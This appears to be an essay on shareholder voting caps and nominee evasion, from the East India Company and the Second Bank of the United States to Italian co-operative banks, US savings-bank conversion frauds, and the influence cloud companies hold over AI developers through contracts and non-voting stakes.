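That cap is far looser than one vote per member. Each of the five institutions at BPM's 2011 meeting held less than 5 per cent, so the cap would not have reduced their votes. Together they would have had at least four times as many votes as employees with 3 to 4 per cent of the shares. While it lasted, the cap would still have stopped a single bidder from buying control on the market.

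Smaller popolari kept one vote per member, the holding cap and the right to refuse members. The decree raised their maximum number of proxies from 10 to 20 and set a minimum. It also let them issue securities whose holders could appoint some of the directors, which gave investors a way to gain influence without changing the members' votes.

### The defence of the co-operatives and the court cases

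In *Le mani sulle banche popolari*, the journalist Gianfranco Fabi called the decree an unjustifiable act of power that would bring the popolari under political control and the influence of big finance. The union Uilca accepted in its evidence to parliament that the sector needed reform, and said it had worked to end cosy arrangements at BPM, but it wanted to keep one vote per member (Uilca, 2015). The Bank of Italy had favoured a reform within the co-operative model as recently as 2011.

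The best evidence for the co-operatives was their record in the financial crisis. According to Tarantola, the popolari and the banks in their groups increased their lending by almost 2 per cent in 2009, while lending by the whole banking system fell by 0.7 per cent. This helped local businesses, but the banks' high share of bad loans by 2014 suggests that some of the lending was unwise. A long recession, though, would have hurt any bank that lent mainly to small firms. Tarantola also cited a 2010 European study which found that co-operative banks were more stable than profit-seeking ones, but less so once they listed on a stock exchange. On that evidence, the case for converting BPM, a listed bank, was stronger than the case for converting a small local one.

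Opponents challenged the reform in court several times. In 2016 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by the region of Lombardy. Members of several popolari then argued that no emergency justified a decree, and that the law in effect took their property. A member who opposed conversion could withdraw and ask the bank to buy back their shares, but the bank could limit or delay payment to protect its capital. Two converted groups, UBI Banca and Banco BPM, told the Constitutional Court that they had returned 94.8 and 93 per cent of these shares, respectively, without paying for them (Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza n. 99* (2018)).

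The court rejected this challenge too. The limit on payments was harsh for members who had joined a co-operative and now held stock in an ordinary company. But if every member who objected could have withdrawn their money, the reform might have drained the capital it was meant to strengthen.

By early 2020 only two of the large popolari, Sondrio and Bari, had not complied, according to FIRSTonline. That July the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Adusbef and Others* (2020) that the €8 billion threshold restricted the free movement of capital, because it could deter foreign investors. Such a restriction is lawful if it serves a public interest, such as financial stability, and goes no further than necessary. The court left Italy's Council of State to decide whether the threshold met that test. The popolari's association claimed that the judges had recognised a violation of a fundamental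 freedom (FIRSTonline), which overstated the ruling.

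## Voting caps and nominee shareholders in the East India Company and the Second Bank of the United States

Employees at Banca Popolare di Milano won elections without nominees, but rival factions at the East India Company used them in the 1760s. They put stock into friends' names before an election to create extra votes, then took it back afterwards. Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a more elaborate voting rule in 1816, but stockholders evaded it the same way, using powers of attorney so that their friends did not have to attend. In both cases, some of the people who should have enforced the limits took part in the evasion or tolerated it.

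### Vote splitting at the East India Company

The East India Company was a British trading company that came to govern much of India. Its stockholders, called proprietors, elected 24 directors each year and voted on the dividend. According to *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes, a charter of 1698 gave one vote for £500 of stock and allowed no member more than five votes. By the 1760s the cap had fallen to one vote per person, which still required £500 of stock.

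The owner of £10,000 of stock could turn one vote into 20 by transferring £500 to each of 19 friends. The friends became the legal owners, so the register correctly listed the stock as theirs. Only a private promise obliged them to vote as the original owner wished and to give the stock back.

Robert Clive, the general who had won Bengal for the company, had a large personal interest in its elections because hostile directors could stop paying him about £27,000 a year. This was the company's rent for land around Calcutta, which the ruler of Bengal had assigned to him. Laurence Sulivan, the most powerful director, was his enemy. Clive spent £100,000 on stock and divided it among people he could depend on. The stock traded well above its face value. If he paid £160 for every £100 of stock, his money made 125 votes. If it bought stock with a face value of £100,000, it made 200.

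Sulivan's side also split stock and won the election of 1763, and the directors stopped the company's payments to Clive. A year later the proprietors wanted Clive to return to Bengal as governor, but he refused while Sulivan led the company. Sulivan lost his position in April 1764, and the company restored the payments to Clive for ten years.

Splitting was cheap because the faction still owned the stock afterwards. Suppose a faction borrowed £160,000 at 5 per cent to buy stock with a face value of £100,000, and the company paid a 6 per cent dividend, as it did in the early 1760s. The faction would pay £8,000 a year in interest and collect £6,000 in dividends, so its 200 votes would cost £2,000 a year, or less than £1 per vote per month. The serious risk was a fall in the stock price, since a 10 per cent drop would cost the faction £16,000, or £80 a vote.

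According to a critic of the directors, these contests led some of the company's officials in India to disobey orders, because they knew control in London might change at the next election and trusted that new directors would spare them. The critic also said that directors were reluctant to discipline anyone whose friends might turn up to vote.

### Parliament's holding periods

Splitting also helped speculators who had no interest in choosing directors. They could buy stock, vote for a higher dividend and sell when the price rose. The company raised its dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and later to 12½ per cent, when it could hardly afford to. In 1767 Parliament restricted the dividend and barred proprietors from voting on stock they had held for less than six months. Clive had once proposed a similar limit on voting, when many of his own supporters had already held their stock long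 enough to qualify.

The rule made splitting riskier, but factions still did it. The critic complained that directors now brought in temporary stockholders six months before each election, "at the risk of their own fortunes". Sulivan and his allies bought and split stock on credit to win the election of 1769, but bad news from India lowered the price in May and left several of them deep in debt.

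In 1773 Parliament extended the holding period to twelve months, raised the minimum holding for a vote to £1,000 and gave larger holders up to four votes. The table compares the votes a proprietor could cast honestly with the votes the same stock could produce if split into the smallest holdings that qualified for a vote.

| Stock owned | Votes in one name before 1773 | Votes if split before 1773 | Votes in one name from 1773 | Votes if split from 1773 |
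|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| £1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| £3,000 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| £6,000 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| £10,000 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| £100,000 | 1 | 200 | 4 | 100 |

Parliament's changes cut the advantage of splitting £10,000 of stock among nominees from twenty times as many votes to two and a half times as many. Very large holders still gained many votes by splitting. Parliament also replaced yearly elections of the whole board with four-year terms, with six directors elected each year, so a faction with no directors had to win three elections in a row to get a majority.

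Much of the burden of this reform fell on small proprietors. By one count, more than 1,200 of them lost their vote because they owned less than £1,000. A long holding period also keeps a genuine buyer from voting right away to replace bad directors, and gives those directors a year's warning.

### Hamilton's compromise

In his 1790 *Report on a National Bank*, Alexander Hamilton, the first American Treasury secretary, proposed a graduated scale in which each additional vote took more shares than the last, and no stockholder could have more than 30 votes. He argued that if every share carried a vote, a few large stockholders could easily combine to monopolise the bank's power and benefits. He also rejected giving each stockholder a single vote, because large investors would then have less weight than they deserved, and less than their own security and the bank's might require.

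Hamilton also did not want investors living abroad to influence the choice of directors through proxies, because he thought such a bank was "a political machine of the greatest importance to the State" and not just private property. The case for limiting control of AI developers rests on a similar public interest.

Congress used the same scale in the Second Bank's charter, the *Act to incorporate the subscribers to the Bank of the United States* (1816). The federal government held a fifth of the 350,000 shares, and the President appointed five of the 25 directors. The other stockholders elected the remaining 20. A stockholder with 200 shares got 30 votes: one for the first two shares, four for the next eight, five for the next 20, five for the next 30, five for the next 40 and ten for the last 100. Shares beyond 200 carried no votes.

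| Shares owned | Votes in one name | Votes with each share in a different name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 15 | 60 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 30 | 200 |
| 1,172 | 30 | 1,172 |

The scale could be exploited at the bottom, where a single share earned a full vote. This was much easier in 1816 than under Hamilton's plan, because the Second Bank's shares cost $100 and his cost $400. A shareholder reached the cap at 200 shares, which were 0.8 per cent of the capital Hamilton proposed but less than 0.06 per cent of the Second Bank's. A merchant of moderate wealth could own that many, and so had a reason to register more shares in other people's names.

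Other charter rules encouraged splitting or failed to prevent it. No subscriber could initially take more than 3,000 shares, and if investors asked for more shares than were available, the commissioners would cut the largest subscriptions first. Anyone who wanted a large holding was therefore safer applying under many names, even if they did not care about votes. Stock had to be in a holder's name for three months before it carried a vote, but this rule did not apply to the first election. Subscribers also paid only $30 a share at the outset.

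### George Williams and the 1,172 names

On 25 November 1818, Congressman John C. Spencer of New York introduced a resolution calling for a committee to inspect the books of the Second Bank of the United States. The committee reported in January 1819. It charged, among other things, that the judges at the bank's first two elections had let many people cast more than 30 votes each by posing as attorneys for the registered shareholders. According to the committee, the judges, directors and officers knew that these people owned the shares themselves.

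The best-known example is George Williams, a director of the bank's Baltimore branch, who is said to have registered 1,172 shares in 1,172 names and voted them all by power of attorney. The committee's charge makes the method credible, but the number is less certain because Financial History (2018) describes Williams's part in the Baltimore frauds without mentioning his votes. If the number is right, he cast 39 times the charter's maximum of 30 votes, and outvoting him would have taken 40 other investors who each had the maximum and held 8,000 shares between them.

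Proxies made this practical. Elections took place in Philadelphia, about 100 miles from Baltimore, and nobody could have brought 1,172 people there to vote as told. With proxies, Williams needed only their signatures. The charter allowed only stockholders living in the United States to vote by proxy, as Hamilton had wanted, but it did not limit how many proxies one person could hold. Under Banca Popolare di Milano's limit of three, Williams would have needed 293 people to attend, including himself.

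If the committee was right, the bank's officials already knew about the nominees and let their votes count, so a better way to detect them would not have helped. A voting cap does little when the people who count the votes want the evaders to win or do not want to quarrel with them.

### The frauds at the Baltimore branch

Williams was speculating in the bank's stock with James A. Buchanan, the branch's president, and James W. McCulloch, its cashier. McCulloch gave his name to *McCulloch v. Maryland*, in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the bank. According to *Financial History*, the three men gave themselves the sole right to make loans against stock, lied to the branch's other directors, falsified its books and sent false reports to Philadelphia. When the scheme collapsed in early 1819, the bank lost more than $1.4 million.

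The bank's ordinary lending policy had made speculation easy by letting stockholders borrow up to 25 per cent more than the face value of their shares, or $125 on a $100 share. A speculator who bought a share for $140 needed only $15 of his own money. If he put each share in a different name, he could control 1,000 votes with $15,000. Banca Popolare di Vicenza took the same risk two centuries later when it lent customers money to buy its shares.

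These loans peaked at $11.2 million in early 1818, according to the National Monetary Commission's *The First and Second Banks of the United States* (1910). That was about two-fifths of the $28 million that private investors had subscribed. One borrower alone owed $1.8 million. In October 1818 Philadelphia had lent $4.7 million in this way and Baltimore $2.4 million, while no other office had reached $1 million. The directors admitted that they deliberately preferred such loans to ordinary business lending.

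The false votes were connected to the fraud only indirectly, through the bank's board in Philadelphia. Stockholders elected most of that board, which set the policy on loans against stock and appointed the directors of the branches. People who wanted to borrow against their shares could split them among nominees to help elect directors who would allow such loans. It is unclear whether Williams's votes decided any seats, and he and his partners could have falsified the branch's books without voting in Philadelphia. A committee of stockholders later blamed the bank's losses on misplaced trust in its agents (Bank of the United States' *Report of the Committee of inspection and investigation*, 1822).

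Borrowers also influenced the board in other ways. When the bank began to reduce its stock loans in Philadelphia by 5 per cent every sixty days, the borrowers protested loudly, claimed that stockholders deserved favourable treatment and sometimes won the directors' sympathy. For several years afterwards, stock loans stayed at about $6 million, a fifth of the bank's lending.

### Oaths against nominees

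The bank's president, William Jones, resigned in late January 1819. His successor, Langdon Cheves, had the support of stockholders in Charleston, South Carolina, who had organised committees to correspond with stockholders in other states. Few of the Charleston stockholders could have attended an election in Philadelphia, several hundred miles away. A ban on proxies would have stopped Williams, but it would also have left the stockholders who wanted reform with almost no say.

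On 3 March 1819 Congress passed an act to enforce the charter's voting rules through oaths, while still allowing proxies. Maryland put similar safeguards into its bank charters. Under one of them, a stockholder who gave a proxy had to swear to being the true owner of the shares and that nobody else had an interest in them. Under another, any stockholder could demand that a voter swear to having paid for the shares in full, or having received them by gift or inheritance, with no understanding that they would go back to the previous owner.

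The Maryland oath about returning shares addressed exactly what Clive's friends had done. It could deter a respectable merchant who would lend his name as a favour but would not lie under oath. It was unlikely to deter someone prepared to falsify a bank's accounts. Enforcing the oath also required proof that it was false, which usually meant proving a private promise between two people who both had reason to deny it. Modern rules on concerted action let regulators infer such a promise from how the parties behave.

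### Whether graduated voting protected small holders

The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from New York. *When did Ownership Separate from Control?* (Hilt, 2008) uses 1823 records of a state tax on corporate capital, together with company charters, to study who owned the state's corporations and how they voted. Large shareholders dominated many of these companies, sat on their boards and could use company resources for their own benefit. Many companies had responded by giving large holdings fewer votes per share.

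Among the companies whose shares traded publicly, those with such rules were worth more. This would be consistent with the rules protecting small investors, who would then pay more for the shares. But well-run companies may have been more willing to adopt the rules, in which case the rules did not create the extra value. A company's charter shows only how many votes a person could lawfully cast, and Hilt's result does not show how many investors split their holdings. If splitting was common, either the rules protected small investors despite it or the higher share prices have another explanation.

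In *Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations* (2013), Hilt examined which corporations created in New York up to 1825 had graduated voting scales. The pattern across industries fitted the view that small investors used the scales to protect themselves from controlling shareholders.

Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler offer a different explanation in a work that is one of the main sources *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024) cites on the subject. They argue that many early shareholders were also customers. Merchants bought shares in a local bank to be sure of getting loans, and farmers bought shares in a turnpike because they used the road. An investor who took control of a local monopoly could raise prices or refuse to serve competitors. On this account, graduated voting protected people who depended on the company's services. That is closer to the purpose of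 limits at an AI developer than protecting investors' returns is. The two explanations are compatible, because a shareholder who was also a customer could lose both as an investor and as a customer.

Scholars give different reasons for the disappearance of the voting scales. Hansmann and Pargendler argue that the scales lost their purpose as customers stopped owning the companies they relied on and governments regulated or took over services such as roads. The historian Colleen Dunlavy, whose work *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* also cites, describes a broader change in which Americans stopped treating shareholders as something like citizens and began to give power in proportion to money.

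The demand for capital probably mattered too. Railways and factories needed large sums, and limits on votes discouraged large investors, as they later did at Italy's co-operative banks. Splitting shares among nominees also made the limits harder to defend, because they restrained only the large shareholders who obeyed them.

Legislatures set shareholder voting rules one charter at a time until general incorporation laws, which let anyone form a company without a special act, made one vote per share the usual rule. In its December 1817 session, Maryland's legislature gave one bank the Second Bank's voting scale, with its cap of 30 votes, but allowed one vote per share at another, according to *Laws of Maryland*.

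## Nominee buyers in the conversion of American savings banks

A depositor-owned American savings bank can become an ordinary company by selling shares, which its depositors have the first right to buy. Each buyer usually signs a declaration much like Maryland's old oath against nominees. Outside investors have still bought shares through depositors by supplying the money and sharing the profit. In some of the best-documented cases, Robert Ross, Bert Fingerhut and Mark Ristow wanted to resell the shares, whereas the nominees at the East India Company and the Second Bank supplied votes.

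### How depositors get the first shares

When an American savings bank converts to stock form, depositors have to pay for their shares, whereas British building societies gave them to members free. *Conversions from Mutual to Stock Form* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the main federal rules, which cover savings associations. Other savings banks convert under similar state rules. Two-thirds of a savings association's directors must adopt a plan of conversion, and members holding a majority of all eligible votes must approve it.

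People who had money in the bank on a record date at least a year before the board adopted the conversion plan get first priority to buy shares. The employees' stock plan comes next, followed by certain later depositors, other voting members and finally the public. A bank can set the minimum qualifying deposit at $50. The record date keeps first priority from people who open an account when they hear of a conversion, but not from an investor who opened accounts years earlier at every bank that might convert.

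The shares are attractive because the buyers' money stays in the bank. Suppose a bank with $100 million of its own capital sells all its shares for $100 million. The buyers then own a bank with about $200 million of capital, before costs. The old depositors keep a claim on the original $100 million, but it pays out only if the bank liquidates. The shares may be worth less than $200 million, since the bank might use the money badly, but they can easily be worth more than the $100 million the buyers paid.

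If depositors order more shares than the bank is selling, the bank first tries to give each of them 100 shares. It then divides the rest mainly by the size of their deposits, and the public gets no shares.

### Limits on buying and holding

Federal rules limit purchases during the conversion and holdings for three years afterwards. The change-of-control rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Change in control of a national bank or Federal savings association* (2023), have no time limit.

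| Who | Limit | When |
|---|---|---|
| One person, or a group of associates or people acting in concert | Up to 5% of the stock sold, if the bank sets a limit; between 5% and 10% with the regulator's approval | In the conversion |
| All directors, officers and their associates together | 25% to 35% of the stock sold, with the higher figures for smaller banks | In the conversion |
| The employees' stock plan | 10% of the stock sold | In the conversion |
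| Anyone | 10% of any class of shares without the regulator's approval | For three years afterwards |
| Anyone | 60 days' notice before acquiring 25% of the votes, and often before acquiring 10% | At any time |

The bank chooses its own purchase limit and can set it far below 5 per cent. Once the limit is in the plan, nobody may knowingly exceed it. The three-year limit of 10 per cent counts proxies as well as shares. If someone exceeds that limit without approval, the bank must ignore their votes above it.

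During the conversion, nobody may agree to transfer shares, or the right to buy them, to someone else. The bank may not lend anyone money to buy its shares, which is what Banca Popolare di Vicenza did. Others may lend the money, but the loan must not hide an agreement to hand over the shares.

According to the SEC's *Mutual-to-Stock Conversions*, a warning to investors, banks typically require buyers to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are buying for their own account and have no agreement or understanding about selling or transferring the shares. That declaration makes a nominee's purchase unlawful even when the nominee and the investor together stay within the purchase limit. Prosecutors can show that the declaration was false without proving that anyone sought control.

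### What ten depositors were worth

New Haven Savings Bank in Connecticut became NewAlliance Bancshares in April 2004. It sold 102,493,750 shares at $10 each and let each depositor order up to 70,000, or less than 0.07 per cent of the total. Depositors with accounts on 30 June 2002 ordered more shares than were on offer, so nobody else received any.

Trading began on 2 April. Ross, who had bought shares through depositors, put the profit at $5.25 a share on about that day, which implies a price of about $15.25. He withheld 45 per cent of the profit for tax and generally promised each depositor a fifth of the rest. The table applies his terms to an eligible depositor who orders the maximum, alone or with nine nominees, and assumes that the bank fills every order.

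| | One depositor | Ten depositors, nine of them nominees |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| Cost | $700,000 | $7,000,000 |
| Profit before tax | $367,500 | $3,675,000 |
| Profit after 45% withheld | $202,125 | $2,021,250 |
| Paid to nominees | $0 | $363,825 |
| Kept by the investor | $202,125 | $1,657,425 |

An investor who uses ten depositors rather than one makes about eight times as much money. The nominees also benefit. A depositor who could afford only 1,000 shares would make $5,250 before tax, while a nominee would get $40,425 after tax without risking anything. The other depositors lose out because they receive fewer shares.

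The ten orders might not all succeed, because the bank divided the shares mainly by deposit size. That is probably why John Lucarelli, who found depositors for Ross, asked one of them for her bank statements.

### Ross and the seven depositors

Ross had opened his own account too late to qualify. According to the SEC's complaint, he and two other investors, Chance Vought and George Kundrat (an SEC employee in the 1980s), put up $4.9 million to buy 490,000 shares through seven depositors.

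The paperwork described the money as loans at 7 per cent interest. Under the real agreement, the depositors would transfer the shares to the investors, who would bear any loss and decide when to sell. Ross and two of the depositors signed one-page agreements that set out how the profits would be divided. Ross told one of the two to say, if anyone asked, that the money had come from his family.

The investors sold the shares between April and August 2004 for about $6.7 million. The SEC (2005) put their total profit at about $1.75 million. This was roughly $3.60 a share, less than the $5.25 on which Ross had based the depositors' payments.

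The SEC's complaint does not explain how the investigation began, but it was under way by 13 August 2004. On that date Lucarelli, who had learned of it, had $88,000 of his fee sent back. Unlike an eighteenth-century promise to return East India Company stock, which might have left no record, the scheme left plenty of evidence. Ross had paid for the seven orders with seven cashier's cheques for $700,000 each, all from the same bank, and the depositors had signed their certificates over to the investors' companies within days of the first trades.

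Some depositors in the wider investigation were less forthcoming. The SEC subpoenaed 14 of them in July 2006 and went to court in late 2007 to enforce the subpoenas (Tracy 2007, *SEC Asks District Court To Enforce Subpoenas*). A bank that suspects a depositor is a nominee cannot compel anyone to hand over records in this way.

Ross pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison. An SEC lawyer told American Banker that Ross appeared to be the first investor to face criminal charges for such purchases (*Abuses, and a Warning on Mutual Conversions*). Ross's lawyer argued that he had done what "thousands of other people did in hundreds of other bank conversions", according to the New Haven Independent's *“Bank Scam Mastermind” Sent to Prison*. The claim was self-serving and probably exaggerated, but later cases showed that Ross was far from the only one. The judge thought a widespread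 practice called for more deterrence.

Kundrat paid $474,279 in profits and interest, plus a $120,000 penalty. A jury convicted Lucarelli, but the judge threw out the verdict because her instructions had not given jurors enough guidance in a "novel" prosecution (Worcester Business Journal, *Judge Tosses Conviction in Bank Fraud*). Chaim Citronenbaum, who also exploited the conversion, received a three-year sentence for bank and tax fraud (New Haven Independent, *Bank Scammer Gets 3 Years*).

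Together, the schemes at NewAlliance deprived about 2,100 depositors of 790,000 shares, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *Investors to get $3.3M in NewAlliance settlement*. Each depositor lost an average of 376 shares, or just under $2,000 of profit at Ross's figure. Few people would investigate a loss of that size, and depositors who received smaller allotments could not have known that nominees were partly responsible. The SEC later distributed about $3.3 million to those who filed claims, at $4.19 for each lost share (SEC's *Court Orders Distribution in NewAlliance Bancshares IPO Fraud*, 2009).

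### Fingerhut, Ristow and schemes that lasted a decade

Fingerhut, a former research director at the brokerage Oppenheimer, made more than $12 million with his nominees from 65 bank offerings between 1997 and 2007, according to the SEC (2007). He paid for accounts at mutual banks across the country and waited for the banks to convert, whereas Ross looked for depositors once a conversion was under way. The accounts were in Fingerhut's own name and those of a childhood friend, the friend's brother and a nephew.

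The nominees agreed in writing to give him the shares or the proceeds (CU Times' *SEC Verifies Long Held Fears of Investors Joining CUs*, 2007). Some banks accepted only local residents, a rule that can keep out an honest investor from another state, but two of the nominees opened accounts at such banks with false identity cards and utility bills.

The SEC had questioned one of the nominees, Robert Danetz, during its NewAlliance investigation, and he lied. The questioning may have led investigators to Fingerhut, though the SEC's announcement does not confirm it. Fingerhut pleaded guilty and gave up $11 million. The court sentenced him to 24 months in prison and fined him $75,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Wall Street Executive Sentenced to 24 Months In Prison* (2007).

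Ristow, a retired property investor, used his cousin and his sister-in-law as nominees in 23 conversions between 1994 and 2007. According to the SEC (2007), he paid for the shares, controlled their sale and kept most of the profit, which was more than $3 million. The cousin, Andrew Crabb, spent over a decade opening accounts around New Jersey, giving his own home address to avoid suspicion. Crabb also supplied a letter in which his employer appeared to offer Ristow a job, to help Ristow join a New Jersey credit union.

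The SEC credited several agencies with help in the Ristow case but did not explain how they found him. He forfeited $2.85 million and went to prison. His relatives avoided prison (CU Times' *Conspirator in Former CU Stock Deals Gets Jail Time*, 2008) but returned a combined $263,389 in profits and paid $175,000 in penalties.

Both men escaped detection for about a decade or longer, which suggests that banks could not recognise a careful nominee from an order form. Having to give up the profits deters people only weakly, because someone who expects even a small chance of escaping detection still gains on average. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but it did not stop James Sterling. The SEC (2010) accused him of secretly using his daughter to buy shares in 51 offerings until October 2008, more than a year after Fingerhut's sentence.

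Much of what these investors did would have been lawful if they had used their own money and their own names. The ABA Journal's *Bank-Buying Strategy Backfires* notes that anyone may open accounts at mutual banks in the hope of a conversion. A depositor may also sell the shares on the first day of trading. The offence lies in agreeing beforehand to pass on the shares or the profit, and in signing a declaration that denies the agreement.

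### How regulators decide that buyers act together

The federal rules define acting in concert in two ways. The first covers people who knowingly take part in a joint activity, or act in parallel, towards a common goal of acquiring control, even without an express agreement. The second covers people who pool their votes or other interests in shares for any common purpose, under a written or unwritten understanding. Ross and his depositors were not seeking control, so only the second definition fits them.

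Regulators presume that certain people are acting together, because an understanding between them is hard to prove. Those people can rebut the presumption with written evidence that the regulator finds sufficient. Some presumptions apply only to changes of control, not to purchases in a conversion.

| Sign | Buying in a conversion | Acquiring control |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives who share a home | Counted together | Presumed, if immediate family |
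| Immediate family living apart | Needs proof | Presumed |
| Cousins or nephews living apart | Needs proof | Needs proof |
| Unrelated people at one address | Needs proof | Needs proof |
| Companies under common control | Presumed | Presumed |
| An agreement about acquiring or voting shares | Presumed once someone shows the agreement exists | Presumed once someone shows the agreement exists |
| Money from the same person | Evidence of an agreement | Evidence of an agreement |
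| Identical orders or votes | Evidence of an agreement | Evidence of a common goal |

Relatives of a bank's directors and senior officers are an exception, because the rules can count them together with those insiders even if they live apart. The Federal Reserve's rules for mutual holding companies, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Regulation MM*, also define associates. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation presumes that immediate family members act together in changes of control at the banks it supervises (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

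These tests would have missed most of the nominees if investigators had known only their names, addresses and family ties. Ristow's sister-in-law counts as immediate family under the control rules, but she lived in a different state, so the purchase rules would not automatically have added her shares to his. His cousin falls outside the definition of immediate family, as do Fingerhut's nephew and childhood friend. Investigators could treat each of them as part of a group only after finding the agreement, which the nominees had sworn did not exist.

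An older federal rule presumed that people were acting in concert if one lent another the money to buy a savings association's stock, or helped arrange the loan (Code of Federal Regulations). Under such a rule, the loan notes in Ross's scheme would have been enough to establish the presumption, without proof of the profit-sharing behind them. The present list has no separate item for loans, though a loan to buy shares might count as an agreement about acquiring them. Restoring the old presumption would help only if somebody also checked where buyers' money came from, because an investor could still move the money through a depositor's account months before the sale.

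Stricter tests for nominees would also catch innocent people. Parents often lend their adult children money, and thousands of depositors may order the maximum number of shares because the price looks low. A rebuttable presumption is a reasonable compromise, as long as ordinary savers can overcome it without hiring a lawyer.

### Buying for profit and buying for control

Ross, Fingerhut and Ristow had little use for the votes. Ross's group held less than half of 1 per cent of NewAlliance and sold everything within five months. The purchase limit of 70,000 shares per person would have made it very expensive to control NewAlliance through nominees. An investor would have needed 147 people buying the maximum to hold more than 10 per cent of the bank, and 733 for a majority.

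At a small bank that limited each buyer to 5 per cent, three buyers could together hold 15 per cent and eleven could hold 55 per cent, if the bank filled their orders. Anyone who controlled all those shares would also break the three-year limit on holdings, but the bank could disregard the extra votes only if it discovered the arrangement.

The best-known American example of using nominees for votes is much older. George Williams is said to have used 1,172 names in Baltimore. The modern prosecutions are a poor guide to how often people try the same thing at savings banks. An investor who wants a quick profit has to collect the shares or the money soon after the sale, which creates records. An investor who wants control needs only the nominees' votes and can leave the shares in their names for years, though a nominee who legally owns the shares might sell them or vote independently.

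Insiders can build up a large holding without nominees. At the smallest banks, directors, officers and their associates can together buy 35 per cent of the stock, and the employees' plan can buy another 10 per cent. For three years after the conversion, outsiders need the regulator's approval to hold more than 10 per cent. These rules protect a newly converted bank from raiders, but they also help its existing managers stay in charge.

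The rules do stop managers from gaining still more votes through a charity. A converting bank may give shares to a charity it sets up, and managers could otherwise fill the charity's board with friends who would vote as the managers wished. The charity must therefore vote its shares in the same proportions as everyone else's, so its votes do not change the result. Anthropic avoided the same problem by giving its Public Benefit Fund non-voting stock.

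## Influence over AI developers that does not pass through votes

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no votes. They also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI systems that compete with it, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Limits on votes do not restrict these relationships. Investors can also hold shares through a fund that somebody else runs, or use derivatives to take a large economic stake without appearing on the share register.

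### What cloud companies obtained by contract

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, collected internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the terms of these partnerships, mostly as of September 2024. The published version omits many details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which company had which right.

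In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer. At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions, which would give it time to object or prepare a response. Until July 2024, Microsoft also had an observer who could attend OpenAI's board meetings but not vote. When Microsoft gave up the seat, a spokesperson said it would still receive information from OpenAI.

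Other terms restricted how developers sold their models. OpenAI used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider from 2019. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those on its own API, so it could not launch a new model on its API first, even to test it with a few customers before a wider release.

The developers also promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. By January 2025 Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud. FTC staff call this "circular spending". It reduces the investor's risk, because much of the investment comes back as revenue. One cloud company noted that it could rent the same equipment to others or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

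Some cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. One saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one partnership let engineers work inside the other company. A developer has less bargaining power when its partner can continue the work without it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

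Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, partly dissented from the decision to publish the FTC staff's study, and one other commissioner joined him. The Lexington Institute, an American think tank, argued in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* that the study contained no disturbing findings. The staff did not claim that anyone had broken the law, and they noted that partners had used their consultation rights to varying degrees. The documents are good evidence that cloud companies had ways to influence developers, but weak evidence of how often they did so. The clearest known case of such influence is Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023.

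### The British merger reviews

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, reviewed the same three partnerships and did not open a full investigation into any of them. British merger law can apply when one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which is much less than control. A minority stake or a supply contract can contribute to that influence.

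| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small for the law to apply |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but this had not grown into control |

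Only the Google decision is evidence that a cloud partner lacked influence over Anthropic. The Amazon decision rested on the size of Anthropic's British business, which does not measure how much Anthropic depended on Amazon. The CMA found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not later moved from influence to control, which would have counted as a new merger. A supplier's influence can grow gradually through a series of contracts even if no single contract amounts to such a change.

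OpenAI has since become freer to buy computing capacity from Microsoft's rivals. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and it gave up that right in the October 2025 restructuring. In the same deal, however, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

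### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 per cent after the November 2026 listing, according to an amended prospectus reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both stakes consist of non-voting Class N stock.

Amazon provided much of its money to Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. Converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake sharply, to 23.8 per cent. The notes that Amazon and Google hold convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At the offer price of $83, a note that converts at $2.09 can be exchanged for shares worth about 40 times the loan.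 Such a lender has no reason to ask for its money back, so the notes give Amazon little of the power that creditors usually have. By contrast, OpenAI's investors in 2024 could reportedly have turned their stakes into debt if the company did not restructure.

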